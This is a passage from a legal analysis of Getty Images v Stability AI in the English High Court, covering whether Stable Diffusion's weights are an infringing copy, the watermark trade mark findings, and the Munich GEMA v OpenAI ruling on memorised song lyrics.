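Getty argued at the start of the trial that section 27 itself defines "infringing copy", which left little scope for looking at the rest of the Act. The judge disagreed, relying on a 2018 pensions case, *G4S v G4S Trustees*, in which Mr Justice Nugee had to interpret "pensionable service", another phrase with a statutory definition. He said that the ordinary meaning of a defined phrase helps in interpreting the definition, because the phrase is "seldom an arbitrary label". She thought this applied directly. Parliament had chosen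 the word "copy", and section 17 gives that word a meaning, so an infringing copy must be a copy.

She then applied this to Stable Diffusion and found that exposure to photographs during training alters the model's weights, but the weights do not store those photographs and never have. They are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". She held that the copying during development was "of no relevance", and called Getty's central submission, that the model is an infringing copy as soon as it is made, "entirely misconceived". Six weeks later, when she gave permission to appeal, she accepted that "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ" on this question.

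She also gave a separate reason, based on the word "making". She held that making an intangible article means producing the record of the information, because the record is what enters the UK, rather than creating the information itself (here, the training). On this view, the act a court must imagine taking place in London is something like writing the finished weights to a file, which reproduces no photographs.

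This distinction is less clear than it looks. During training, the software keeps the weights in memory and overwrites them at every step, so some record of them exists from the beginning. One could argue that training produces the final record. The judge dealt with the point in a few sentences and did not consider this argument.

Section 27(4), which the judge did not discuss, gives her conclusion some support. It creates a presumption about when an article was made, for use where the parties dispute whether the article is an infringing copy. The presumption applies only if a party has shown "that the article is a copy of the work". Parliament therefore seems to have expected an infringing copy to be a copy of the work. Getty could answer that section 27(4) is only a rule of evidence for articles that happen to be copies and does not limit the main definition.

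Getty still has a respectable argument based on the wording of section 27(2) and (3), which mentions only the making of an infringing copy. Parliament could also have required the copy to reproduce the work, but did not. Taylor Wessing (2026) called the position "arguable either way" and expected the Court of Appeal to keep in mind the broader consequences of deciding that something can be an infringing copy without being a copy.

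Those consequences could reach well beyond AI. A historian in New York might photocopy library books without permission while writing her own book. If her book reproduces nothing from them, few people would call it an infringing copy, even though the photocopying was part of making it. Getty could reply that she might have written the same book without a photocopier, while the weights come directly from computations on the copied pictures. But a court would then need a rule about how closely the copying must be connected with the making, and section 27 has none.

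### Importing the results of copying abroad

Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane KC, argued that the purpose of the Act supported her reading. She said copyright owners need to be able to stop people from infringing abroad and then importing the results into the UK, because otherwise a developer could avoid UK copyright by training its model in another country.

The judge was not persuaded, writing that the Act protects copyright owners against infringement that involves copying, and that if a model is not an infringing copy, Parliament cannot have intended section 27 to cover it. This does little to answer Lane, because it assumes the interpretation she was disputing. A better answer is that section 27(3) still covers much of what worried Lane. For example, a company that copies films abroad and sends the copies to the UK, on discs or as files, is importing infringing copies. On the judge's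 interpretation, the section excludes only products that were made with the help of copies but have never contained one.

When the judge decided that an article can be intangible, she quoted Lord Bingham's statement that nobody else may "reap what the copyright owner has sown". He was describing the owner's exclusive right to copy a work, so his statement is consistent with her view that the Act protects against copying and does not give the owner a claim to everything that others gain from the work. Read without that context, the statement would also support Getty's argument that the model is an infringing copy, since Stability benefited from the photographers' work.

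A similar argument had failed in *Sony v Ball*, though the judge did not mention that case on this point. Ball said that he exported about 90% of his chips, and that copies made in consoles abroad did not infringe UK copyright. Sony's barrister objected that an exporter could then trade safely from one country while Sony had to pursue his customers in others. Laddie would not stretch the words of section 296 to prevent this. He said Parliament could easily have written a wider prohibition. By the time he ruled, amendments to the Act had largely filled the gap. Getty had one advantage over Sony, because section 27(3) expressly covers things made abroad.

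### The reasoning in numbered steps

The judge's reasoning can be reduced to five premises and a conclusion:

1. Importing or distributing an article is secondary infringement only if the article is an infringing copy.
2. An article can be intangible, so the weights are not excluded merely because they are a file.
3. An infringing copy must be a copy, which means that it must have contained a reproduction of the work at some moment, however briefly.
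4. "Making" an intangible article means producing the record that enters the UK. It does not include the training that determined what the record contains.
5. The weights of Stable Diffusion have never contained a reproduction of any of Getty's works.
6. Therefore the weights are not an infringing copy, and Stability did not infringe copyright by importing or distributing them.

Getty agreed with premise 1, argued for premise 2 and conceded premise 5, so it has to deny premise 3, that an infringing copy must be a copy. Slaughter and May reported that this was the basis of Getty's appeal, in which it argued that the judge had given too little weight to the explicit wording of section 27(3).

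Getty also has to deny premise 4, about the meaning of "making". If making the weights means only producing the finished file, then making them in London would not have reproduced any photographs. The claim would then fail even if an article could be an infringing copy without being a copy.

Another claimant might accept the judge's interpretation of the Act but dispute premise 5, that the weights have never contained a reproduction. A photographer who could prove that a downloadable model had memorised one of her pictures could argue that its weights contain a copy. The ruling does not prevent this argument, because Getty did not argue memorisation.

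Stability disputed premise 2, that an article can be intangible. If a higher court agreed with Stability, downloading a model would fall outside sections 22 and 23 whatever the model contained, and so would downloading a pirated e-book.

### What Stability knew

The judge had decided that the weights were not an infringing copy, so she did not need to consider whether Stability knew or had reason to believe that they were. She considered it anyway in case a higher court disagreed with her.

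Stability's defence was that it did not know or believe that the model reproduced any of its training pictures, and knew of nothing that would have led a reasonable person to think so. The judge pointed out that this did not answer the case against it. If she was wrong about the law, the weights would be an infringing copy because pictures were copied during training, and the relevant question would be what Stability knew about the training.

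She found that Stability knew or had reason to believe that copyright protected pictures like Getty's and that copying them required consent. She found that it also knew or had reason to believe that Stable Diffusion was training on LAION's lists, which LAION had drawn from a public archive of the web, and that the training pictures came from the internet without the copyright owners' consent. Stability also knew or had reason to believe that some of the pictures had Getty's watermark, she found, since otherwise the model could not have produced it.

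Stability had admitted the general point about copyright in its defence. It called no witness specifically to give evidence about what it knew, but several witnesses touched on the subject. Konstantinov, the research scientist, said that people in the AI world were generally talking about copyright. Mr Wagrez said he had understood that it was "problematic having Getty Images in the dataset".

In internal messages on 7 June 2022, more than two months before the public release, Mostaque and others discussed the need to get "watermarks out of the dataset". They thought that, depending on "the PR/legal fight", they might be able to train only on public domain works. The messages included predictions that people would complain about a model trained on their copyrighted work without payment once they saw it as a threat to their livelihoods, and that there would be "a ton of noise" whether or not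 Stability was legally in the clear.

In a chat on 4 February 2023, Rombach and others discussed ways to remove watermarks and described pictures with watermarks as "half the data". Four days later, Joe Penna of Stability said in an email that none of the models in staging and development was fit for release. He gave copyright as one reason and said the models were replicating logos and copyrighted artworks. In March, his colleague Conner Ruhl reported "watermarks and furniture" 20% of the time. In April 2024, Mr Vencu, the computing specialist whom Stability did not call as a witness, wrote that web addresses with "getty" in the domain were "clearly coming from a getty website".

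These messages prove different things. Penna's email was about what the models generated, so it would have been more useful to the outputs claim that Getty had dropped. The messages from 2023 and 2024 came after v2.0 was released in November 2022, so they cannot show what Stability knew then, although people could still download the model afterwards. The June 2022 chat is better evidence because it came before all the releases. It shows that the people involved expected a dispute and were unsure how it would end. The judge did not require proof that they thought the training was unlawful. She considered it enough to set out what they knew about the pictures and where the pictures came from.

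Getty also set out its allegations to Stability in a letter of claim in January 2023 and a detailed claim that May. Anyone at the company who had not thought about the matter before would have had to do so then.

Getty asked the judge to infer knowledge from Stability's decision not to call Vencu as a witness. She thought there might have been more scope for such an inference here than on the question of who had released v1.x, where she had refused a similar request, but the other evidence was sufficient without it. The issue may not have been in dispute at all. After the trial, the parties gave her an agreed "decision tree" showing which findings would lead to which result. It indicated that Stability admitted knowledge if Getty's interpretation of the Act was correct, which she had not understood to be Stability's position at the trial. If Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy",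 Stability will therefore find it hard to escape liability by saying that it did not know.

### Additional damages

Getty also asked for damages beyond compensation for its losses. Section 97(2) of the 1988 Act allows this for copyright infringement, and 2006 regulations provide a broader basis that also covers other intellectual property rights. Getty argued that Stability knew or had reason to believe that the model was an infringing copy, that it had shown a "cavalier attitude" and infringed many rights on a "blatant and widespread scale", and that its business depended on infringing copyright and database right.

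The judge held that she could not award additional damages for copyright infringement because Getty had dropped or lost all its copyright claims. The arguments about Stability's knowledge and business model did not change this. She accepted Stability's submission that its models were producing new content in the UK "against which Getty Images have no claim".

The allegation of a cavalier attitude could in principle have supported an award of additional damages under the 2006 regulations, because Getty had won part of its trade mark claim. But the judge had found only some instances of trade mark infringement and could not say that they were widespread or had continued after v2.x. She saw "no basis whatsoever" for the award, but added that Getty might be able to make such a case in the country where Stability had trained the model.

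The judge refused additional damages under section 97(2) because she had found no copyright infringement. If the Court of Appeal found infringement, that reason would no longer apply, and a court might then have to decide how flagrant Stability's conduct was. The June 2022 chat would be an obvious starting point for Getty.

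## November 2025: the watermarks and the trade mark findings

Getty's trade mark claim did better than its copyright claim. It concerned pictures with a synthetic watermark, meaning a Getty Images or iStock watermark generated by the model. Getty relied on sections 10(1) (identical marks), 10(2) (similar marks that are likely to confuse people) and 10(3) (harm to a well-known mark) of the Trade Marks Act 1994. It won under 10(1) and 10(2), but only for some versions of Stable Diffusion and on the basis of three pictures.

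### Why the model draws watermarks

Both experts told the High Court that Stable Diffusion generates Getty watermarks, often distorted, because some of its training pictures had them. This is a form of memorisation, but of a detail that many pictures share. If training had repeated a single watermarked photograph, the model would have memorised the whole photograph. To reproduce the watermark separately, it probably needed many different pictures with the same watermark. Their captions would have differed, which makes it hard to predict which prompts will produce a watermark. The experts agreed that some prompts often produce one and others hardly ever do.

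Stability's staff knew about the watermarks before the first release. On 28 July 2022 Bill Cusick, a prompt engineer, wrote that they were appearing in architectural pictures about once in every 20 to 25 attempts. In September a message on Hugging Face, which also reached Mostaque by email, warned that prompts with the words "vector art" very often produced a repeated iStock watermark.

The obvious remedy is to remove watermarked pictures before training, but there is no evidence that anyone did this for v1.1. The developers used a filter for v1.2, but the model still generated watermarks. The experts thought a filter had probably been used for later versions too. Stability's expert, Professor Brox, found it surprising that engineers can build such complicated models but not a filter that is always accurate.

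Stability's staff worked harder on preventing watermarks before releasing SD XL. In March 2023 they discussed retraining it on a "Dewatermarked" version of the LAION data. One of them suspected some Getty pictures had escaped removal because people had copied them to Pinterest. Joe Penna reported that an early test version produced a watermark "every other generation", but that he had not yet seen one from its successor. The clean-up may have had a side effect, since a colleague thought the random furniture appearing in pictures was somehow related to the "watermark killer".

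### What Getty had to prove

Before the judge could apply the trade mark tests, Getty had to prove that at least one UK user of each version of the model had probably generated a picture with a Getty Images watermark, and that at least one had probably generated a picture with an iStock watermark. Each version needed separate proof because the training pictures and filters differed between versions.

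A threshold of one picture is low, but Stability did not plead the defence that the watermarks were too rare to justify a court's attention. Instead, it argued in closing that Getty had not proved that any UK user had ever received a watermarked image. For v1.x, this was hard to reconcile with Stability's earlier concession that watermarks occurred to a "non-trivial" extent. Its barrister, Hugo Cuddigan KC, said he had been referring to the extent worldwide.

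Getty had agreed in 2023 not to rely on prompts that contained its own trade marks, so it needed examples in which the user's prompt did not include them.

### Getty's experiments

Professor Farid and Getty's solicitors, Fieldfisher, tested seven versions of the model. A Ms Varty chose most of the prompts. As in the outputs claim, some were Getty's own captions, either copied or reworded by ChatGPT. She wrote others herself, including imitation captions about events such as football matches and short prompts such as "Obama, news photo". The table counts the watermarked pictures from these experiments that Getty relied on.

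| Version | Copied captions | Reworded captions | Other prompts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.2 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 19 |
| v1.3 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 |
| v1.4 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 22 |
| v2.0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| v2.1 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 22 |
| SD XL 1.0 and v1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row come from 2,600 attempts. In separate experiments for its abandoned outputs claim, Getty did obtain one watermarked picture from SD XL, of the actor Donald Glover, and three from v1.6, of the Gabba cricket ground. One of the Gabba prompts included the words "Getty Images", so Getty's 2023 agreement ruled it out.

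These experiments proved that the models could generate watermarks, but not how often they did so for ordinary users. Ms Varty accepted that she had only wanted watermarks and would have kept using a prompt that produced them even if the pictures were ugly or absurd. Both experts thought her prompts probably overstated how common watermarks were. The judge decided that a prompt could support Getty's case only if real users typed similar ones.

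The judge found no evidence that users had entered Getty's captions as prompts. One of the copied captions, about Barack Obama welcoming the French president, is 63 words long. Getty argued that people might paste in a caption to get a similar picture without paying for a licence. It had analysed 470,000 prompts from customers of its own image generator, and 690 of them shared at least five words with a Getty caption.

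Stability answered this with 10,000 prompts that its own users had entered on three days in March and April 2025. Only one, "a flower in the middle of the desert", matched a Getty caption by five words or more, and anyone might write that phrase. The match rate found among Getty's customers would have produced about 15 matches. Getty's witness, Ms Gagliano, accepted in cross-examination that the users of the two products behaved differently.

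The reworded captions failed for the same reason, as did the imitation captions, which closely followed Getty's house style, including its American date format. One was about a "Fred Smith of Brittingham Hotspur".

That left prompts with the phrases "news photo" and "vector art", which accounted for 17 of the 95 pictures in the table. Two real users had typed "vector art" and received iStock watermarks. The only real example for "news photo" was a picture of Donald Trump behind bars, which came from v1.5, a version that was not part of the case. The judge nevertheless thought it reasonable to infer that UK users of the other early versions had typed the phrase to make pictures look realistic. Professor Farid had explained that users of image generators often repeat stock phrases, such as the name of a camera lens, to do this.

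### Stability's experiments

Stability also tested whether other people's prompts would produce watermarks. In one experiment, it took 1,000 random prompts from a public collection of Stable Diffusion pictures and made 4,000 attempts with each of v1.4, v2.1, SD XL 1.0 and v1.6. None produced a watermark. In another, it used 525 prompts that Getty's customers had copied from captions, and generated about 2,100 pictures with each of the same versions. The only possible watermarks were two very distorted ones on a single picture.

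These samples were too small to settle much. If n independent attempts produce no watermark, a common rule of thumb for the highest rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

p ≈ 3 / n

For 4,000 attempts, this gives an upper limit of 0.075%, or about one picture in 1,300. Mostaque said in October 2022 that DreamStudio users had already made more than 170 million pictures. At that rate, over 120,000 of them would have had watermarks. The real limit is higher, because several attempts used the same prompt and were not independent.

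The experts thought the random prompts probably understated how common watermarks were, partly because the collection may favour artists. The judge accepted that neither side's experiments could give a reliable rate.

### The pictures from real users

Getty also collected 26 watermarked pictures that other people had generated. It knew the full prompt for eight and could initially identify the model version for only six.

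Five of the images came from v2.1. Getty conceded that the watermark on one was too blurred to count. The other four showed a musician, two girls hugging, and two views of a Japanese temple garden. The person who made the garden pictures wrote on Hugging Face in December 2022 that half the results had something like Getty's grey stamp. They had asked the model only for a temple garden with blossom and "kami", the Japanese word for spirits or gods.

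The sixth was a comic-book picture of a "steampunk musician", which Getty attributed to SD XL. But it dated from 4 March 2023, more than a month before the model's first public release, and came from a chat among Stability's staff. The judge found that the staff had made it while developing the model, so it could not show what the released version did.

She inferred from their dates that some of the remaining pictures came from v1.x. Four came from a single prompt for "vector art" of a factory and were posted on Reddit five days after the public release. At least one had a clear iStock watermark. Others came from a user in the United States, who told Getty in October 2022 that one prompt was producing the iStock watermark more than half the time.

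Nothing showed that any of the 26 pictures came from the UK. Getty replied that the model works the same way everywhere, and Stability offered no reason to think otherwise. The High Court accepted Getty's inference, which is sensible because a prompt goes through the same calculations wherever the user types it.

### The result for each version

The judge found that at least one UK user of v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4 had probably received each kind of watermark. For v1.x she considered only pictures made through Stability's online services, because CompVis had published the downloads. Stability said its official channels accounted for less than 5.5% of all Stable Diffusion pictures, and that UK users made only a fraction of those. She thought that fraction was still likely to be a very large number of pictures.

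For v2.x she reached the same conclusion about Getty Images watermarks, but there was no evidence that any real user had received an iStock watermark.

Getty's trade mark claim failed entirely for SD XL and v1.6. The judge relied on the efforts of Stability's staff to clean the training pictures and on the lack of complaints after release. Getty's staff and lawyers searched Reddit, Discord and Twitter but found no discussion of watermarks from these models, although Reddit users had discussed watermarks from the earlier ones. The judge rejected the Donald Glover and Gabba pictures because their prompts were copied or reworded captions.

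This part of the ruling is open to question, because Getty needed to prove only that one picture with its watermark had been generated in the UK. The experts agreed that a filter misses some watermarked images, and Getty showed that both models could still produce the watermark. People generate so many pictures that even a very rare fault might have affected someone in the UK. But Getty offered no estimate of how rare the fault was, and the judge refused to guess.

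Getty might have found better evidence in Stability's records. In June 2024 Stability's lawyers said the company held more than 243 million pictures made by DreamStudio users. They warned that transferring them would take 472 hours and that storage would be very expensive. Getty then decided not to request the pictures. The judge thought Getty could at least have taken a sample, especially since it had always stressed how important the case was.

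### Who the average consumer is

Courts answer many trade mark questions from the point of view of the "average consumer", an imaginary customer who is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. Because the term covers a range of people, a court can find that a mark is likely to cause confusion if it would confuse a significant proportion of them, even if many others would not be confused.

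By the end of the trial, both sides accepted that there were at least three kinds of average consumer. People who downloaded the model needed considerable technical skill, those who used Stability's service for software developers needed somewhat less, and DreamStudio users only needed to know how to use a website. Getty wanted to add members of the public who might see a watermarked picture on a friend's or colleague's screen. The judge refused, because people share pictures that look good and a watermark spoils them. The people who had shared such pictures online were mostly pointing out the odd watermarks to others who understood them.

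Stability said its users would show the highest degree of attention, since they were making pictures to their own specifications. Getty said members of the general public would show little. The judge decided that everyone would show at least a moderate degree.

The parties also disagreed about the terms and conditions. DreamStudio's terms made users "solely responsible" for the pictures they generated, and the licence for the downloaded model contained a similar clause. Stability argued that a careful consumer would read both. It cited a 2025 Court of Appeal decision about a fried chicken chain, in which drunk late-night customers were not treated as average consumers, and said that people who ignore terms and conditions should not be treated as average consumers either.

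The judge saw no sensible comparison between the two. She thought a reasonably careful person might well download the model without clicking through to a dense licence. DreamStudio users had to accept the terms, so they would at least have skimmed them, but they were unlikely to remember the details when a watermark appeared.

### Why Stability was responsible for the watermarks

A company infringes a trade mark only if it itself uses the mark in the course of trade. Stability argued that its users made the pictures, so any use of the marks was theirs.

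European case law, which the judge applied, gives this argument some support. Google does not use a trade mark merely by letting advertisers choose it as a search keyword. When a trader lists counterfeit goods on eBay, the trader, rather than eBay, uses the mark. Amazon did not use a perfume brand's mark by storing bottles for another seller, because it was not trying to sell them itself. The EU's Court of Justice has said use requires "active behaviour" and direct or indirect control.

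The judge held that Stability had done more than these companies. It had trained the models from v2.x onwards and could have removed the watermarked pictures first. It had also offered v1.x through its own services, where it filtered the results for harmful content. Taylor Wessing (2025) noted her conclusion that Stability, not its users, had "affixed" the watermarks to the pictures and put the pictures on the market.

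Cuddigan first told the court that users were completely in control, then accepted that this was an overstatement. Farid contrasted the model with Photoshop, where the user decides what every part of the picture looks like. He said a detailed prompt gives the user more control in Stable Diffusion, but "at some point I push a button and I lose control". Stability had also argued that nobody wants a watermark on a picture, which hurt its case because it implied that users who asked for a temple garden and got Getty's banner had not chosen the banner.

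This reasoning is easier to accept for v2.x than for v1.x, where CompVis researchers had led the work. The judge nevertheless held that Stability took responsibility for v1.x's training data by offering the model through its own services. A company that hosts another developer's model could therefore be responsible for watermarks it had no part in putting into the training set.

Stability also argued that a watermark on a generated picture was not a commercial message. It relied on a 1990s case about collectable cards of footballers in England shirts, where the court held that the card company had not used the team's three lions badge as a trade mark. The judge thought the watermarks were different because they appeared where Getty normally puts its name, and people used to watermarks on photographs could take them as a sign of where a picture came from.

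The users' technical knowledge did not change this. Skilled users would know that the watermark came from the training pictures and would not think Getty had made the image. But a significant proportion might think Getty had licensed its collection to Stability for training. Some DreamStudio users might think that the picture itself came from Getty.

Her evidence for this belief was thin, consisting mainly of the October 2022 message from the American user asking Getty whether the pictures were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed Getty's material. When Getty replied that there was no connection, he wrote that he had "kind of assumed as much", but the judge still considered him confused enough to have asked. She could also rely on her own impression, since English courts do not require evidence from confused customers.

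Finally, she rejected the suggestion that this was private use by consumers. Customers paid for Stability's online services, and Stability supplied the model as part of its business.

### Identical marks: section 10(1)

Section 10(1) covers the use of an identical mark for identical goods or services, and Getty does not have to prove that anyone is likely to be confused. A mark counts as identical if the differences are so small that the average consumer may not notice them. In an earlier case, "Web-Sphere" was identical to WEBSPHERE despite the hyphen.

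The court had ordered Getty to choose four pictures for the comparison:

- a picture of Obama, which v2.1 had generated from a copied caption;
- one of the Japanese temple garden pictures, which a real user had made with v2.1;
- a picture of spaceships, which v1.2 had generated from a "vector art" prompt in Getty's experiments;
- a picture known as the Dreaming Image, which a real user had made with a "vector art" prompt and an unidentified version.

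The iStock watermarks on the spaceships picture and the Dreaming Image were identical to the registered mark. Spaceships partly hid some of the watermarks on the first picture, but the judge did not think this would matter to the average consumer.

Getty's claim that its mark had been copied identically failed for the Getty Images watermarks. On the temple garden picture, the second word appeared to read "imaiges", and the judge thought people would notice the extra letter. The watermark on the Obama picture differed from Getty's word mark only by an added apostrophe and a missing space, so she would have treated it as identical. She excluded it because there was no evidence that real users typed captions like the one that had produced it.

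Getty also had to show that its registrations covered what Stability supplied. It suggested that users would call the generated pictures photographs, but the judge did not accept that they were photographs. She cited an old ruling that jam is not a dessert sauce, even though people put it on desserts. For the iStock marks, she held that the pictures were "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics" and that Stability's online services were "digital imaging services". Stability objected that image generators did not exist when Getty registered the marks, but the judge regarded the generators as a new way of providing the same kind of service.

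Getty therefore succeeded under section 10(1) only for iStock watermarks from v1.x. The judgment is inconsistent about which images support this finding. The main discussion relies only on the spaceships picture, because nobody knew which version had made the Dreaming Image, but the closing summary cites both.

### Similar marks and confusion: section 10(2)

Under section 10(2), the mark and the goods or services need only be similar, but the use must create a likelihood of confusion. Confusion includes a mistaken belief that two businesses are economically linked. Stability conceded some similarity, so the dispute was about confusion.

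The judge found "imaiges" highly similar, though not identical, to Getty's mark. Customers rarely compare two marks side by side and rely on imperfect memory. The garden picture also looked like something Getty might supply, unlike many generated pictures with missing limbs or several copies of the same person. Orrick's *Pixels at Dawn* (2025) highlights her finding that a clear watermark in the usual place can suggest origin or an economic link. On this basis, Getty won under section 10(2) for the Getty Images watermark generated by v2.1 and the iStock watermarks generated by v1.x.

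| Version | Mark | Had a UK user received one? | Section 10(1) | Section 10(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1.x, through Stability's services | iStock | Yes | Infringed | Infringed |
| v1.x, through Stability's services | Getty Images | Yes | Not infringed | No finding |
| v2.x | iStock | Not proved | Not infringed | Not infringed |
| v2.x | Getty Images | Yes | Not infringed | Infringed, based on a v2.1 picture |
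| SD XL and v1.6 | Both | Not proved | Not infringed | Not infringed |

The second row is odd, because the judge had found that UK users of v1.x did receive Getty Images watermarks. But none of Getty's four chosen pictures had a Getty Images watermark from v1.x. After seeing a draft of the judgment, Getty asked her to consider 17 more pictures from its experiments. She repeated the old warning that a trial is not a dress rehearsal and refused, because neither side had made submissions about those pictures at trial.

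The extra pictures might not have helped Getty much. Elsewhere in the judgment, the judge reproduced two of the v1.2 pictures generated from "news photo" prompts. Each had two extremely distorted watermarks, and she described the watermarks and the pictures as plainly "off". The more garbled a watermark is, the less likely people are to connect the picture with Getty.

For the same reason, the judge could not extend her findings to every watermark from the same version of Stable Diffusion. In an ordinary trade mark case, a trader puts the same logo on thousands of products, and one comparison is enough. Stable Diffusion generates a different watermark on a different picture each time, so a court has to look at each example. She said it was impossible to know from the evidence how many infringing pictures UK users had made.

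### Harm to the marks: section 10(3)

Section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation, and Getty did not need to prove confusion. It had to prove one of three kinds of injury: that Stability's use made the marks less distinctive (dilution), damaged their reputation (tarnishment), or took unfair advantage of them. The case law also requires a change in customers' economic behaviour, or a serious likelihood of one. A court can infer this from the circumstances but cannot assume it.

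On dilution, Getty originally argued that people would use Stable Diffusion to get pictures like its own without paying. The High Court thought this made little sense in a trade mark claim, because the claim covered only pictures with watermarks and the customer would just be replacing one watermarked picture with another. At trial Getty argued that a "proliferation" of such pictures would weaken its marks, but it had no estimate of how many there were and no evidence that the later models were adding to them.

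Getty's tarnishment claim focused on pornography. Its experiments had produced watermarked pictures of the singer Miley Cyrus in states of undress, from prompts that asked only for news photos of her at awards ceremonies. Of at least 1,000 pictures of Cyrus, 19 had watermarks, all from downloaded copies of the model. Getty also wanted to rely on child sexual abuse imagery, but the judge excluded it from the trial, and Getty challenged that decision in the Court of Appeal.

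She accepted that a Getty watermark on accidentally generated pornography would be good evidence of tarnishment. But there was no sign that this had happened to a real user, and she would have expected complaints if it had. Someone who deliberately got round Stability's filters to make pornography would be unlikely to take the watermark as a message from Getty. The Cyrus pictures showed that an innocent prompt could produce such a result, but to find damage to Getty's reputation, she would have had to assume that this had also happened outside the experiments.

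Getty also complained about fakes and poor-quality pictures, since it promotes its photography as authentic and well made. The judge thought this complaint might have succeeded with the right examples, because a distorted picture could harm Getty's reputation if it was still convincing enough for people to connect it with Getty. But Getty had not identified real examples or shown how often they occurred.

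The claim of unfair advantage was the weakest of the three. A watermark makes a picture unusable for most purposes, and Stability had tried to get rid of the watermarks. The judge could not see how Stability benefited from Getty's reputation when its own customers were throwing the pictures away.

### Passing off

The judge left Getty's passing off claim undecided because it seemed to add nothing to the trade mark findings and raised a legal question that the parties had not properly argued. Passing off usually concerns a misrepresentation that affects a customer's decision to buy. Stability's customers saw a watermark only after they had downloaded the model or signed up for a service, and earlier cases suggest the claim may not cover confusion after a sale. Getty did not address this question at trial. The judge offered both sides a chance to make further submissions when she circulated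 her draft judgment, but neither took it.

### If another model reproduces a logo

The judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trade mark findings on 16 December 2025, according to Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI focus on trade mark infringement*. Under her reasoning, a provider can infringe a trade mark without intending its model to draw the mark or knowing that a particular picture contains it. Terms that make users responsible for the pictures they generate will not necessarily protect the provider.

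Cleaning the training pictures is a better defence, and it does not have to be perfect. Getty lost on SD XL and v1.6 even though both could still produce a watermark under unusual prompts. Cleaning matters especially for models that people can download, because a filter on the provider's servers does not apply to copies run elsewhere. Version 2.x could still be downloaded at the time of the trial.

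A provider's position may be stronger if the user asks for the logo. The judge thought people might feel responsible for a picture they had deliberately tried to make, and contrasted this with a watermark that appears unprompted. She did not have to decide a case where the user asked for the logo, because Getty had excluded prompts containing its marks.

The logo's position in the picture may also matter. Getty's own witness agreed that a news photograph of an Intel sign would not make customers think they were dealing with Intel. If a model draws a sports company's logo on a runner's shoe, people may likewise see it as part of the scene. They are more likely to think a banner across the whole picture shows who supplied it. The judgment allows for this distinction, but a court would have to consider the particular picture.

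Future defendants will probably also argue that such pictures are too rare to matter, an argument Stability did not make. Both sides would then need evidence of how often the model reproduces the mark. Taylor Wessing expects this evidence to be important, "assuming it can even be calculated". The experts in this case thought a precise figure would require far more pictures and a much wider range of prompts than either side had tried. A provider that keeps its users' prompts and pictures already has much of that material. A trade mark owner who wants to prove more than a handful of infringements will have to ask for it.

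## Rulings in Germany and the EU on whether AI models contain copies

On 11 November 2025, a week after the London judgment, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics from their training data. The same court reached a similar conclusion about a music generator in July 2026. Germany shares its basic copyright rules with the rest of the EU, whose Court of Justice is considering its first case about generative AI.

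### Song lyrics in GPT-4

GEMA, a German collecting society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. The songs included Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright*. GEMA said GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models behind ChatGPT, had memorised the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word.

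OpenAI answered that its models do not store specific texts and only reflect statistical patterns, according to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*. Stability made a similar argument about Stable Diffusion, which Getty accepted. Because GEMA did not accept OpenAI's argument, the Munich court had to decide whether the models contained the lyrics.

The court held that they did, and that memorising the lyrics in this way counts as reproduction. According to CMS, it did not matter to the court that the lyrics existed only as probability values spread over many parameters (weights). It was enough that the model could produce them in recognisable form.

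The probabilities help to explain why a long verbatim answer is good evidence. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and gives every possible next token a probability. The chance of producing a particular passage of n tokens is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the probability of one token, given those before it. If every token in a 100-token verse had a probability of 50%, the model would produce the verse about once in 10³⁰ attempts. At 99% per token, it would do so more than a third of the time. The court noted that for memorised content these probabilities "reached very high values – often close to 100%", in the translation given in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*.

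GEMA's evidence was ChatGPT's answers to simple prompts. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde*, a critical commentary, objects that the court relied on selected screenshots and on prompts that merely "looked simple", then drew much broader conclusions about AI training. Its criticism of those conclusions is fair, since nine famous songs are weak evidence of how much of its training data a model memorises. But selection matters less for the songs themselves, because if a chatbot reproduces a verse that was not in the prompt, without looking it up online, the words must have come from the model.

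Okoń writes in *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law* that most German and international scholars consider memorisation to be reproduction. He attributes the minority view to Leistner and Antoine, who argue that memorisation falls outside the reproduction right because nobody can identify a specific work within the parameters. The Munich court looked at whether the model could produce the lyrics, so it did not need to locate them. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to use a similar test.

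### Why the mining exception did not help OpenAI

EU law allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. Mining means automated analysis that generates information, such as patterns and correlations. OpenAI relied on Germany's version of this exception, in section 44b of the German Copyright Act.

The court accepted that the exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling training data. It did not extend the exception to lyrics that remain in the finished model, because by then they no longer serve any analysis. In its reasoning, the court referred to a 2024 Hamburg ruling that rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, which compiled Stable Diffusion's training list.

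Lawyers have read this part of the judgment differently. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, reports that the exception did not apply to training itself. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), the judgment confirms that the exception covers training as long as the model memorises nothing. Open Future's reading fits the court's reason better, since a model that has memorised nothing retains no copy. Developers would still face uncertainty under that reading, because they cannot be sure in advance which works a model will memorise.

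OpenAI also argued that owners who put their works online had implicitly consented to this use, but that did not save it either.

### Who was responsible, and what the court ordered

The court held OpenAI, rather than its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics and was responsible for their architecture. The users had typed only simple prompts. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith had reasoned similarly when she held Stability responsible for Getty's watermarks, but she did so under trade mark law and never ruled on the same question in copyright.

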